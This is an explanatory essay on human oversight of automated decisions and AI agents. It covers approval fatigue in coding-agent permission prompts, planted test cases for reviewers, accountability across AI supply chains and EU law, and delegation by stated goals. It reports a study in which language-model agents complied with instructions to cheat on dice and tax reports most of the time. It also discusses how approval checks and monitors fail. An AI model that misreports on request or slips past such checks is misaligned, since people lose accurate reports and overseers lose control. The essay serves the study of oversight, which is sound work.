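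Most participants would have earned more by always following either system, so the experiment gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory one. Real employers give their staff similar reasons. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

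### One dangerous command

People who supervise AI agents make many more decisions than these professionals did, and most of the decisions are dull. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask its user's permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI company Perplexity regards approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately.

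Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how much these approvals protect anyone. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6 per cent). An automated check, which Anthropic has since made the default in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

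The check blocked 937 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that it let through, so requiring every command to pass both the check and a tester would have raised the total blocked to 943.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks very much like the effect of habit, although people who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with, and Anthropic does not say whether it placed the command at random. Fatigue within a session cannot fully explain why testers approved the command, because about five out of six of those who saw it early approved it before they had had much time to get tired.

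The test setting limits how far the 13.6 per cent figure applies to ordinary work. The testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if something went wrong, conditions in which automation bias tends to look strongest. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the command was obviously dangerous, so they may have done better than a tired programmer facing a subtle risk. Anthropic also sells the product and had an interest in the result. The comparison is with the average person clicking through prompts, and a careful reviewer might do much better. In an earlier test on 52 risky actions that agents had actually attempted, the automated check missed 17 per cent, and Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with it was "arguably a regression". Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

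Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of the sessions with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users were not randomly assigned to a method, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

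In everyday use, people approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests to take single actions, but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. Anthropic sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. Part of the gap probably comes from preference. People may reject a plan for their own project just because they want something different, but few have strong views on a command that lists the files in a folder. The rejections do at least show that users will say no to an agent when they understand the question and care about the answer.

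### What an override rate can show

The 97 per cent says very little about how carefully people were reviewing, because most of the requests may have been safe. A reviewer's override rate, the share of requests she refuses or changes, depends on three other things:

*override rate = (share of requests that are bad × share of those she catches) + (share that are good × share of those she wrongly refuses)*

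Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous. One reviewer refuses 90 of the dangerous requests and 210 harmless ones. Another refuses 3 dangerous requests and 297 harmless ones, which is what refusing at random would produce on average. Both have an override rate of 3 per cent, so the rate alone does not show whether a reviewer is catching the dangerous requests.

Regulators have treated reviewers' frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. Some of the guidance warned that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agreed with the algorithm too often. Green objected that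 people who override algorithms usually make the results worse. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

Green wrote before AI agents were in common use, and most of his evidence concerns predictions about people, where a reviewer may have no better information than the algorithm. By contrast, a person who reads an agent's command to delete a database can often see that it is wrong. But Green's objection to counting overrides still holds. If a bank told its clerks to override 2 per cent of scores, they would meet the target even if they had to override scores they had no reason to doubt. The professionals in the Commission's experiment departed from the advice nearly half the time and still passed on its discrimination.

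### Planting mistakes

The bank could learn more by putting files with known mistakes into the clerk's queue and counting how many she catches. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes the same measure for people who work with AI, and Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test, with one planted item per person. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Many countries require software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

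The bank's clerk overrode eleven of her 19,800 scores in a year. Suppose the bank had also planted 50 files with wrong scores, stopping any letters before they went out, and she had caught seven. Her catch rate would be 14 per cent, although with only 50 files the true rate could easily be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. If all eleven of her real overrides were correct, and real mistakes were about as hard to spot as planted ones, the model made roughly 80 mistakes that year and she missed nearly 70 of them. The bank could not have worked this out from the override rate alone. The bank would also need to check some of her overrides, because a clerk who rejected every score would catch every planted file.

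Planted cases can also improve a reviewer's work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a rare letter. They mixed in extra displays that always contained the letter and told the students afterwards where it had been. The students then found more of the real targets. In a second experiment, with two different letters to find, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. If a bank planted only typing errors, its clerks would probably become good at finding typing errors but still overlook the bakery's missing hotel contract. Planted cases can also look unrealistic, as some of the threat images at airports do, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

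Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed test case by giving the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. They would also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people tend to game any measure once it becomes a target.

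### Experiments that tried to improve review

Better information helps, at least when people are paying attention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless by themselves. In one case, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains raw invoices.

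Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
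| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step, which only rearranged it, may have helped, but the result is also consistent with no effect. The best screen took twice as long per decision as the simplest, so someone with 100 requests a day would spend 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The experiment shows how to inform people better, but half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. It could not show whether people would still read the better screen after a month of only safe requests.

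Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared ways of supervising a simulated agent among 113 people with no professional software background. Some were asked to approve each action. Others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of actions blocked when the agent went beyond its instructions was 20 percentage points lower. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they mostly said yes.

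Results for other remedies conflict. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning made non-experts in a simulated medical task less likely to absorb an AI system's bias, but the Commission's professionals were also warned and still followed the discriminatory system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and Green thought the method promising. Schlicker and colleagues tried it with their physicians, and it did not help. In the last stage, those who judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the system's answer first. The sample was small and the system's collapse was extreme, so the method may still work elsewhere, but employers should test it on their own staff before relying on it.

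### What a signature proves

A bank clerk's signature on a decision shows who was assigned to the file, but not whether she judged the case. The record looks the same whether she read everything and agreed or clicked a button without paying attention. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time, so a long history of approvals may reflect only habit and deadlines rather than trust.

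When something goes wrong, organisations can still blame the person who signed off. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a wrong facial-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but others, including the chief, had decided to use the system.

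It can still be fair to hold a reviewer accountable for a signature if she had the time, the training and a clear file in front of her and never opened it. An investigator would need to know what was on her screen, how long she had, how many other files she handled that day and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system. Her catch rate on planted files would also help, especially compared with her colleagues' rates. If she catches 14 per cent and the others catch 80, the problem may well be the reviewer. If they all catch about 14 per cent, disciplining her would probably not help, since her replacement would be likely to do the same.

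That second result would also affect the head of lending. Before the test, she could say that she had relied on her clerks to catch the model's mistakes. Once she knows they miss six out of seven, she can no longer offer their signatures as a safeguard, and she has to justify the arrangement herself if she keeps it. This might tempt the bank to skip the test, but the head of lending would have to explain that decision too.

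## How third-party components divide control over a decision

The head of lending can retrain her clerks and plant test files in their queue, but she cannot inspect or change most of the software they depend on. Other companies built it, and several run it on their own computers. When a loan is wrongly refused, a company she has never heard of may be part of the reason.

### From many officials to many companies

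This difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, first printed in 1980, Thompson (2014) described the many hands problem in government, where it is hard to call any one official morally responsible for a decision. The usual responses were to hold either the person at the top or everyone collectively responsible. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official had helped cause the outcome and had acted voluntarily.

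In 1996, Nissenbaum identified the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues restate the other three: developers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as though it were a moral actor, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. When Nissenbaum was writing, a customer usually received a copy of a finished program, even if some of its code came from elsewhere. If the program failed, an investigator could at least examine that same copy.

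Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that software developers now often rent components that stay on their makers' computers and run each time a request arrives. One of their examples is a home thermostat that relies on a national weather service, which collects readings from other people's thermometers. Few organisations can build an advanced AI model themselves, so many also send their data to another company's model and get an answer back.

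The many hands behind an automated decision are therefore separate companies, each of which still controls its own component after selling access to it. Usually no company controls the whole chain, and the companies involved can vary from one use to the next. For example, a camera system might send a picture to a second company for identification only if it detects a face, and then alert a third company. There may be nobody who knows in advance exactly which companies will contribute to a result.

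Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of a company's view its accountability horizon. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom they deal with, but it may not know who else contributes or how. Suppliers, in turn, often make few checks on their customers, so a company that sells access to a language model may not know that someone is using it to decide who gets a loan.

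Building a system in-house shortens the supply chain but does not eliminate it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites a count of more than 130 software libraries that Caffe, a framework for building neural networks, depends on. A bank with its own copy of a library can keep using the version it tested, but it may not have that choice with a rented service.

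### The bakery's refusal, company by company

In the version of the bakery's story with an AI agent, six suppliers could easily have contributed to the refusal. One developed the language model, and a cloud platform hosts it and sells access. A third company, the system developer, built the lending agent around the model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would call this company an integrator. The other three suppliers are data services. While working on the bakery's application, the agent consults them for the bakery's accounts, its entry in the company register and figures on similar firms. The bank is the deployer.

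A plausible division of control between them looks like this.

| Company | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model | A version of the model, by withdrawing it |
| Cloud platform | Traffic to and from the model, as far as its contracts allow | Which versions it offers, and on what terms | Access to the model |
| System developer | The agent's code and built-in instructions | How the agent uses the model and which services it consults | The agent, for every lender that uses it |
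| Data services | Their own data and the requests they receive | The data and how they calculate it | Their own replies |
| Bank | The application, the letter and any records the system developer shares | Its lending policy and the result of any application | Its own use of the agent |

Only the bank can reverse the refusal, but it knows little about how the refusal came about. The agent classified the bakery's income as too seasonal based on a figure from a data service, the system developer's instruction to be wary of uneven income, and how the model applied that instruction. A clerk could phone the bakery's owner and learn about the hotel contract, but the owner could not tell the clerk what the data service meant by "similar firms".

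Cobbe and colleagues think this makes risk assessment difficult, if not impossible. Assessing risk requires knowing both how a company built a system and how its customers use it, and in many chains nobody knows enough about both. AI agents add to the difficulty. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that an agent may connect to a web service only while the agent is running. The company behind the service may then be unaware that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

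### When a supplier changes its service

Suppose the bakery earns 40 per cent more in December than in February. This is normal, since other bakeries earn about 38 per cent more. Then the service that supplies figures on similar firms merges bakeries into a larger group of food retailers, including supermarkets, whose December income is only 15 per cent higher. The service has a good reason, because averages from a larger group are steadier. It does not tell the bank, which it has never dealt with.

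The agent still receives a percentage in the usual format, so no error appears. But the bakery now looks far more seasonal than its peers. The system developer's routine tests still pass because they use replies saved before the change. The bank might eventually notice that it is refusing more bakeries, but if it gets only eight bakery applications a month, the increase could look like chance for most of a year.

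Thompson's two questions have no tidy answer here. The data service helped cause the refusal but did not know anyone used its figures for lending. The system developer knew that an outside figure could change but did not check for changes. The bank accepted an arrangement that did not require anyone to warn it of changes. Each may be responsible for its own lapse, but none of them chose to refuse loans to bakeries because of busy Christmas trading.

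A change to the language model could have wider effects. A new version might apply "be wary of uneven income" more strictly than the old one did, even though nobody has edited the instruction. Cobbe and colleagues note that suppliers update their models regularly, and that customers may not see the change or be able to reassess the system afterwards.

Updates also make it harder for the head of lending to defend a mistaken refusal as bad luck, even if she tested the agent thoroughly on young firms before using it. A test in March is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in June if two of its suppliers have changed their services in the meantime. Her control over the deployment diminishes unless she repeats the test or someone tells her when to.

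### How the record of a decision gets lost

To find out what happened to the bakery, an investigator would need to know which version of the model was running, what the agent requested from each service and what each service returned. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. A human supervisor may see only the agent's final output, when the important event was an earlier request to another company's service. That company may also control the log, the automatic record of what the software did.

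A small chance of losing each record adds up. Suppose a full reconstruction needs one record from each of the six suppliers, and each supplier independently keeps its record 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all six records exist is:

*0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53*

The bank could fully reconstruct only about 53 per cent of its decisions, even though every supplier looks fairly reliable. For the bank to fully reconstruct 90 per cent, each supplier would have to keep its record about 98.3 per cent of the time.

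The result depends on the assumption of independence. If all six suppliers lost their records for the same tenth of applications, 90 per cent of the decisions would still have a complete record, but only 40 per cent would if each supplier lost a different tenth. Some losses are also predictable. If one supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and the owner complains after 60, the decision cannot be fully reconstructed, even if the other five suppliers kept their records.

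Investigating a complaint may not require all six records. The agent's log and the data service's record might be enough to show why the agent classified the bakery as too seasonal, and the chance of having both is 81 per cent. But a supplier may have a record and refuse to share it. If each supplier released its surviving records only 80 per cent of the time, again independently, the chance of obtaining all six would fall to about 14 per cent.

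### When a credit score counts as the decision

A German case shows how hard it can be to challenge a decision that involves two companies. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

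The data-protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it can be, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend.

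The court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. According to the German court, banks refused loans in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor, so the scoring also affected people significantly, as the article requires. The score therefore played a "determining role", even though the bank issued the refusal.

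The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ's right to information about automated decisions would not apply to SCHUFA, and the lender generally would not have the information. The judgment closes this gap by giving her rights against SCHUFA, which knows how the score works. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless an Article 22 exception applies and the required safeguards are in place.

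The ruling depends on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a law blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about their behavior. If a lender treats a score as one consideration among many, producing the score may not count as a decision. That seems right if an employee has weighed the other considerations properly, though the applicant can rarely check this.

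The judgment fits the bakery's refusal less well than OQ's. If an outside agency had supplied the score of 43 and the bank refused everyone under 50, the agency's score would probably count as the decision. But the AI agent combined replies from several services, and perhaps none of them played a determining role. If so, the automated decision is the bank's own refusal, and the owner has to ask the bank for an explanation it may not have. The CJEU was worried about this same gap, but its judgment closes it only where one supplier's output dominates. The judgment also came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

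### Duties along the chain in the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to several companies in the chain. Suppose the bakery were in Lyon, its owner traded in her own name, and the rules for high-risk lending systems, expected in December 2027, were already in force.

The AI Act calls the developer of a high-risk system its provider, and Article 25 determines who counts as one. According to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, another company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that bought a general-purpose office assistant and used it to assess borrowers would therefore legally become the provider, even if it employed no programmers.

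Cobbe and colleagues objected to this idea when the Act was still a draft, because a company several steps from the model's creation would have to guarantee how someone else had trained and tested it. They feared that some companies would claim to comply when they could not. The Act now requires the original developer to help. Since July 2026, the Act has explicitly included in this help, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and technical access for testing.

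But the original developer doesn't have to provide any of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A bank that ignores such a warning is itself at fault for the lack of help, but that would do little for an applicant whom the system treats unfairly.

Article 25 also requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its developer on the information, technical access and other help the developer needs to comply with the Act. The July amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of parts. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Before the amendments passed, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional agreement to make breaches of the cooperation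 duties punishable.

Two companies can make a written agreement only if they know of each other. In the bakery's chain, the model developer may have a contract only with the cloud platform, and the system developer may be unable to identify every company behind its data services. Schnurr, writing before the amendments became law, proposes passing information along existing contracts, so the platform would get what it needed from the model developer and pass it to the system developer. He would limit the Article 25 duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the system developer about that system.

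This is practical, and a company register would not have to cooperate with every agent that looks something up. But the information would have to be passed on intact at each handover, and Schnurr acknowledges that the article says little about what suppliers further up the chain owe each other. A narrow duty would suit companies that supply components to thousands of customers, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project that produced his paper, though they are not responsible for its conclusions.

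Article 26, as the European Commission sets it out, requires the bank, as the deployer, to monitor the system. If the bank has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and tell the developer and the authorities. Banks satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. The bank must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and make sure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as it controls the logs and the data.

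That qualification is fair, since a bank cannot keep a log it has never had. But it also means that the more of the system a bank rents, the less it must preserve or check. The merged figures for food retailers came from outside the bank, so it would probably have no duty under Article 26 to ensure they were representative. The duty to suspend a risky system has no such exception and needs none, because the bank can always stop using the agent.

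### Notices, contracts and shared logs

The simplest remedy for silent updates is for the supplier to announce them. Schnurr distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer requests, and recommends using both. Suppliers need to send news of updates unprompted, because the bank cannot ask about a change it does not know about. If the data service had announced that "similar firms" now included supermarkets, someone at the system developer could have asked for the old figures or changed the agent's instructions.

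A notice is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. The data service would tell its own customer, the system developer, which would have to understand why supermarkets mattered to bakeries and then tell the bank. If each of the six suppliers made 20 changes a year, there would be 120 notices to assess, most of them unimportant. A better contract might require the supplier to describe each change, give 30 days' warning and keep the old version available during that time. Keeping an old version for longer has a drawback, since updates often repair security flaws.

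Standard contracts tend to favour the supplier. Cobbe and colleagues found that large providers of AI services reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. The AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to publish model contract terms, but companies would be free to ignore them. Contracts are also weakest in an emergency. Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after a serious incident, when a supplier has the most reason to keep quiet, and that regulators may need other ways to make companies cooperate.

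Trade secrets limit how much suppliers will disclose, as OQ discovered. Schnurr suggests varying the method of disclosure according to how sensitive the information is. A supplier could publish a component's purpose and version history, share test results with a customer in confidence, and show its most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted outside reviewer. The bank might then learn that the reviewer was satisfied without learning why. The reviewer's approval could justify using the component, but it would not help the clerk explain a particular refusal.

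Shared logs would make it easier to trace one application through the whole chain. The system developer could attach a reference number to each request, and every supplier could record that number with the time and its software version. The developer could also store a copy of each reply. An investigator would then know what figure the data service had sent, even if the service had deleted its own record. The investigator would still need the service to explain how it had calculated the figure.

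Jenkins and colleagues warn that such records can become a form of surveillance. If all six suppliers kept a complete log, companies with no need to see the bakery's accounts would hold copies of them. The experts suggest layered records that give different people different levels of access. The suppliers might keep only the reference number and version, while the bank kept the financial details. Cryptographic checks could show whether anyone had later altered a record. These are proposals for research, and the workshop did not test whether they would work across competing companies.

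### Should the deployer answer for its suppliers?

Arguably, none of this needs to concern the bakery's owner, because the bank should answer for every component. The bank chose the agent, profits from it and sent the letter. If it could blame its suppliers instead, it could reduce its accountability by hiring more of them. Cobbe and colleagues note that the CJEU has rejected a similar excuse in data protection law, where a company that uses another's platform still has its own obligations.

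The bank also has more control than someone reading its contracts would expect. It can send the same ten invented applications through the agent every Monday without any supplier's permission. If one of them had described a bakery with a busy December, the bank could have noticed the effect of the change in the data service within a week. It would not have known which supplier was at fault, but it could have stopped the agent from refusing applicants until the bank found the cause.

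The main difficulty with leaving everything to the deployer is that a small deployer may have little bargaining power. A small lender, for example, may depend heavily on a cloud platform that has millions of customers and hardly depends on any one of them. The lender usually can't negotiate the platform's standard terms. It could go elsewhere, but Cobbe and colleagues describe a market consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and one of these companies may appear at several points in the same chain. Brown likewise warns that small companies that deal directly with customers may lack the power or access to fix every risk.

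According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers' contracts also typically describe them as "processors", the data protection term for companies that only follow the customer's instructions, even where the suppliers use the customer's data to improve their own services. Courts look at what a company actually does rather than the label, but only once somebody brings a case.

Experts on AI risk tend to put more of the burden on developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 of them who was most responsible for addressing 24 kinds of risk. The experts thought users and the public were the most vulnerable, but considered developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study defined responsibility partly by who is able to reduce a risk, which favours that answer. It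 also covered dangers as broad as cyberattacks and mass unemployment, so it is weak evidence about who should be accountable for a loan decision. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design but had no influence over the results.

The argument that the deployer should answer for a decision is strongest as a rule about whom the owner can approach. She should not have to find six companies, most of which don't know who she is, before anyone reconsiders her loan application. The bank can reconsider it without knowing which component failed. But if accountability stopped at the bank, the data service would have little reason to announce its next change, and other lenders would keep refusing bakeries. The bank and regulators therefore both need a right to question the bank's suppliers, since suppliers may ignore a small lender's questions.

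How much blame the bank deserves depends partly on its size. A national bank that spends millions on cloud services can ask for notice of changes and access to logs, and it is at fault if it never asked. A lender with 40 employees may have been unable to get either. It would be unfair to blame that lender for how another company trained a model, but it could still have tested the agent on ten invented bakeries.

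## What people control when they give an AI agent a goal

People can instruct software by ordering each action, by writing rules, or by stating a goal and leaving the rest to the system. They can predict its behavior best when they order each action, less well when they write rules, and least well when they state a goal. If a small lender tests its agent on ten invented bakeries, how well the lender can then predict the agent's treatment of a real bakery depends partly on which kind of instruction it gave.

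### From orders to goals

Suppose a loan officer uses a program that does only what she tells it. She asks for a bakery's accounts, then its entry in the company register, then its average monthly income. She may not expect the figures it returns, but she knows every action it takes because she ordered each one.

Someone who writes rules for a program does not know what it will do tomorrow, because she does not know who will apply. But if she is given a description of an applicant, she can work out the result from the rules. A bank that refuses every firm with less than two years of accounts could tell the owner of a newer bakery that she would be refused before she filled in the form. Predicting results gets harder as rules accumulate, and a program with 4,000 rules may well surprise the people who wrote it, but they can still trace a surprising result back to the rules that produced it.

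The bank gave its AI agent a goal instead. The head of lending knows what she wants done, but not whether the agent will compare the bakery with firms in its town or in the whole country, or whether it will write to the owner before deciding. She could not work this out from her instruction, even with the bakery's full file in front of her. She would have to run the agent to find out, and a second run might go differently. At most, she can know in advance how often the agent makes mistakes with a certain type of applicant, which is the statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed.

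*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) identifies four features that make a system more of an agent. Each weakens a different part of the person's control.

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone specifying how. Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries and the papers. Someone who gives an agent only the topic leaves it to determine which papers are relevant.
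- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. If the bank's agent drafts a refusal, an officer can read it before the owner does. If the agent emails it, the owner may be the first person to see it.
- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system acts as if someone had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective. An agent with the goal of keeping defaults under 2 per cent could do very well by refusing every borderline bakery, though nobody asked for that.
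- **Long-term planning** means that the system's decisions depend on one another over time, or that it makes predictions far ahead. If the agent classes the bakery as a food retailer at the start, that choice affects every later comparison. An officer who checks only the last step will find that it follows sensibly from the one before.

The features matter most in combination. A factory robot can run for a long time without an operator, but Chan and colleagues do not count it as an agent because it works strictly inside the factory and affects only the product. They use the word "agency" for software to challenge the assumption that developers fully control what they build, but they insist that this does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system.

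Agents can also divide a task and pass the parts to other agents. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a manager agent that delegates to helpers, checks their output and returns to a person only with the decisions a human must make. Suppose the bank's agent must find out whether the bakery can repay £40,000. It asks a helper whether the bakery's income is stable, and the helper asks another to list the months in which income was far from the average. The last helper correctly reports December. Every agent did what it was asked, but the hotel contract was left out because it has nothing to do with which past months were unusual. Nobody at the bank wrote or saw the last question. The manager agent also judges which decisions need a person, so the head of lending cannot even foresee what it will ask her.

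### What a vague instruction does to the person giving it

Stating a goal also spares people from saying exactly what they want done, and some take advantage of this. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game that researchers often use to measure cheating (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025). Each participant privately saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while ten reported sixes would earn 60.

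The first study randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three groups instructed a machine to report them.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Examples | Trained the machine on one of three sets of reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
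| Goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by most people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit gets much the same result and can still deny having asked for it. When Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answer was correct each time. People could therefore foresee the cheating, so ignorance is a poor explanation, at least for the examples.

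The dial had seven settings, so if only the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who chose at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. The drop in honesty persisted when the labels were changed, but the number of dishonest settings may still have contributed to its size. Vagueness cannot fully explain the drop either, because honesty fell by 20 percentage points even among people who wrote explicit rules, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

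People usually instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which can be as exact as a rule or as vague as a dial. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the participants' own description, which was roughly the same as with explicit rules and far less than with the dial. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people. In a fourth study, participants played a tax game in which they declared their earnings and paid 35 per cent of the declared sum to the Red Cross. They intended the machine to declare slightly less of their income than the human, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0. So typing a request to an agent does not by itself make people as dishonest as the dial did. The risk of dishonesty is probably greater when a product offers a ready-made goal,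 such as "maximise recoveries", that the user only has to select.

When instructed to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied only about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Machine agents, which ran on four language models, complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. An employer who delegates to software therefore loses a check she may not have known she had, since some employees would have refused. Reminders about honesty made the models comply less often. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instruction, but it is hard to write such a specific ban for every task an agent might receive.

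The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. But the results with rules, examples and the dial do not depend on any language model, because they measure what people asked for. If a bank's head of lending tells her agent to keep defaults under 2 per cent, and expects it to do so by denying loans to young firms, she has chosen to deny them loans without writing a rule that a regulator could find. To judge her fairly, the regulator would have to ask what she expected the agent to do as well as what she told it.

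### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Someone who cannot foresee an agent's steps may still be able to watch them and intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code. It measured how long each run lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the run length exceeded by only one run in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. The median was about 45 seconds, so most people did not leave the agent alone for long.

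Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its runs, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

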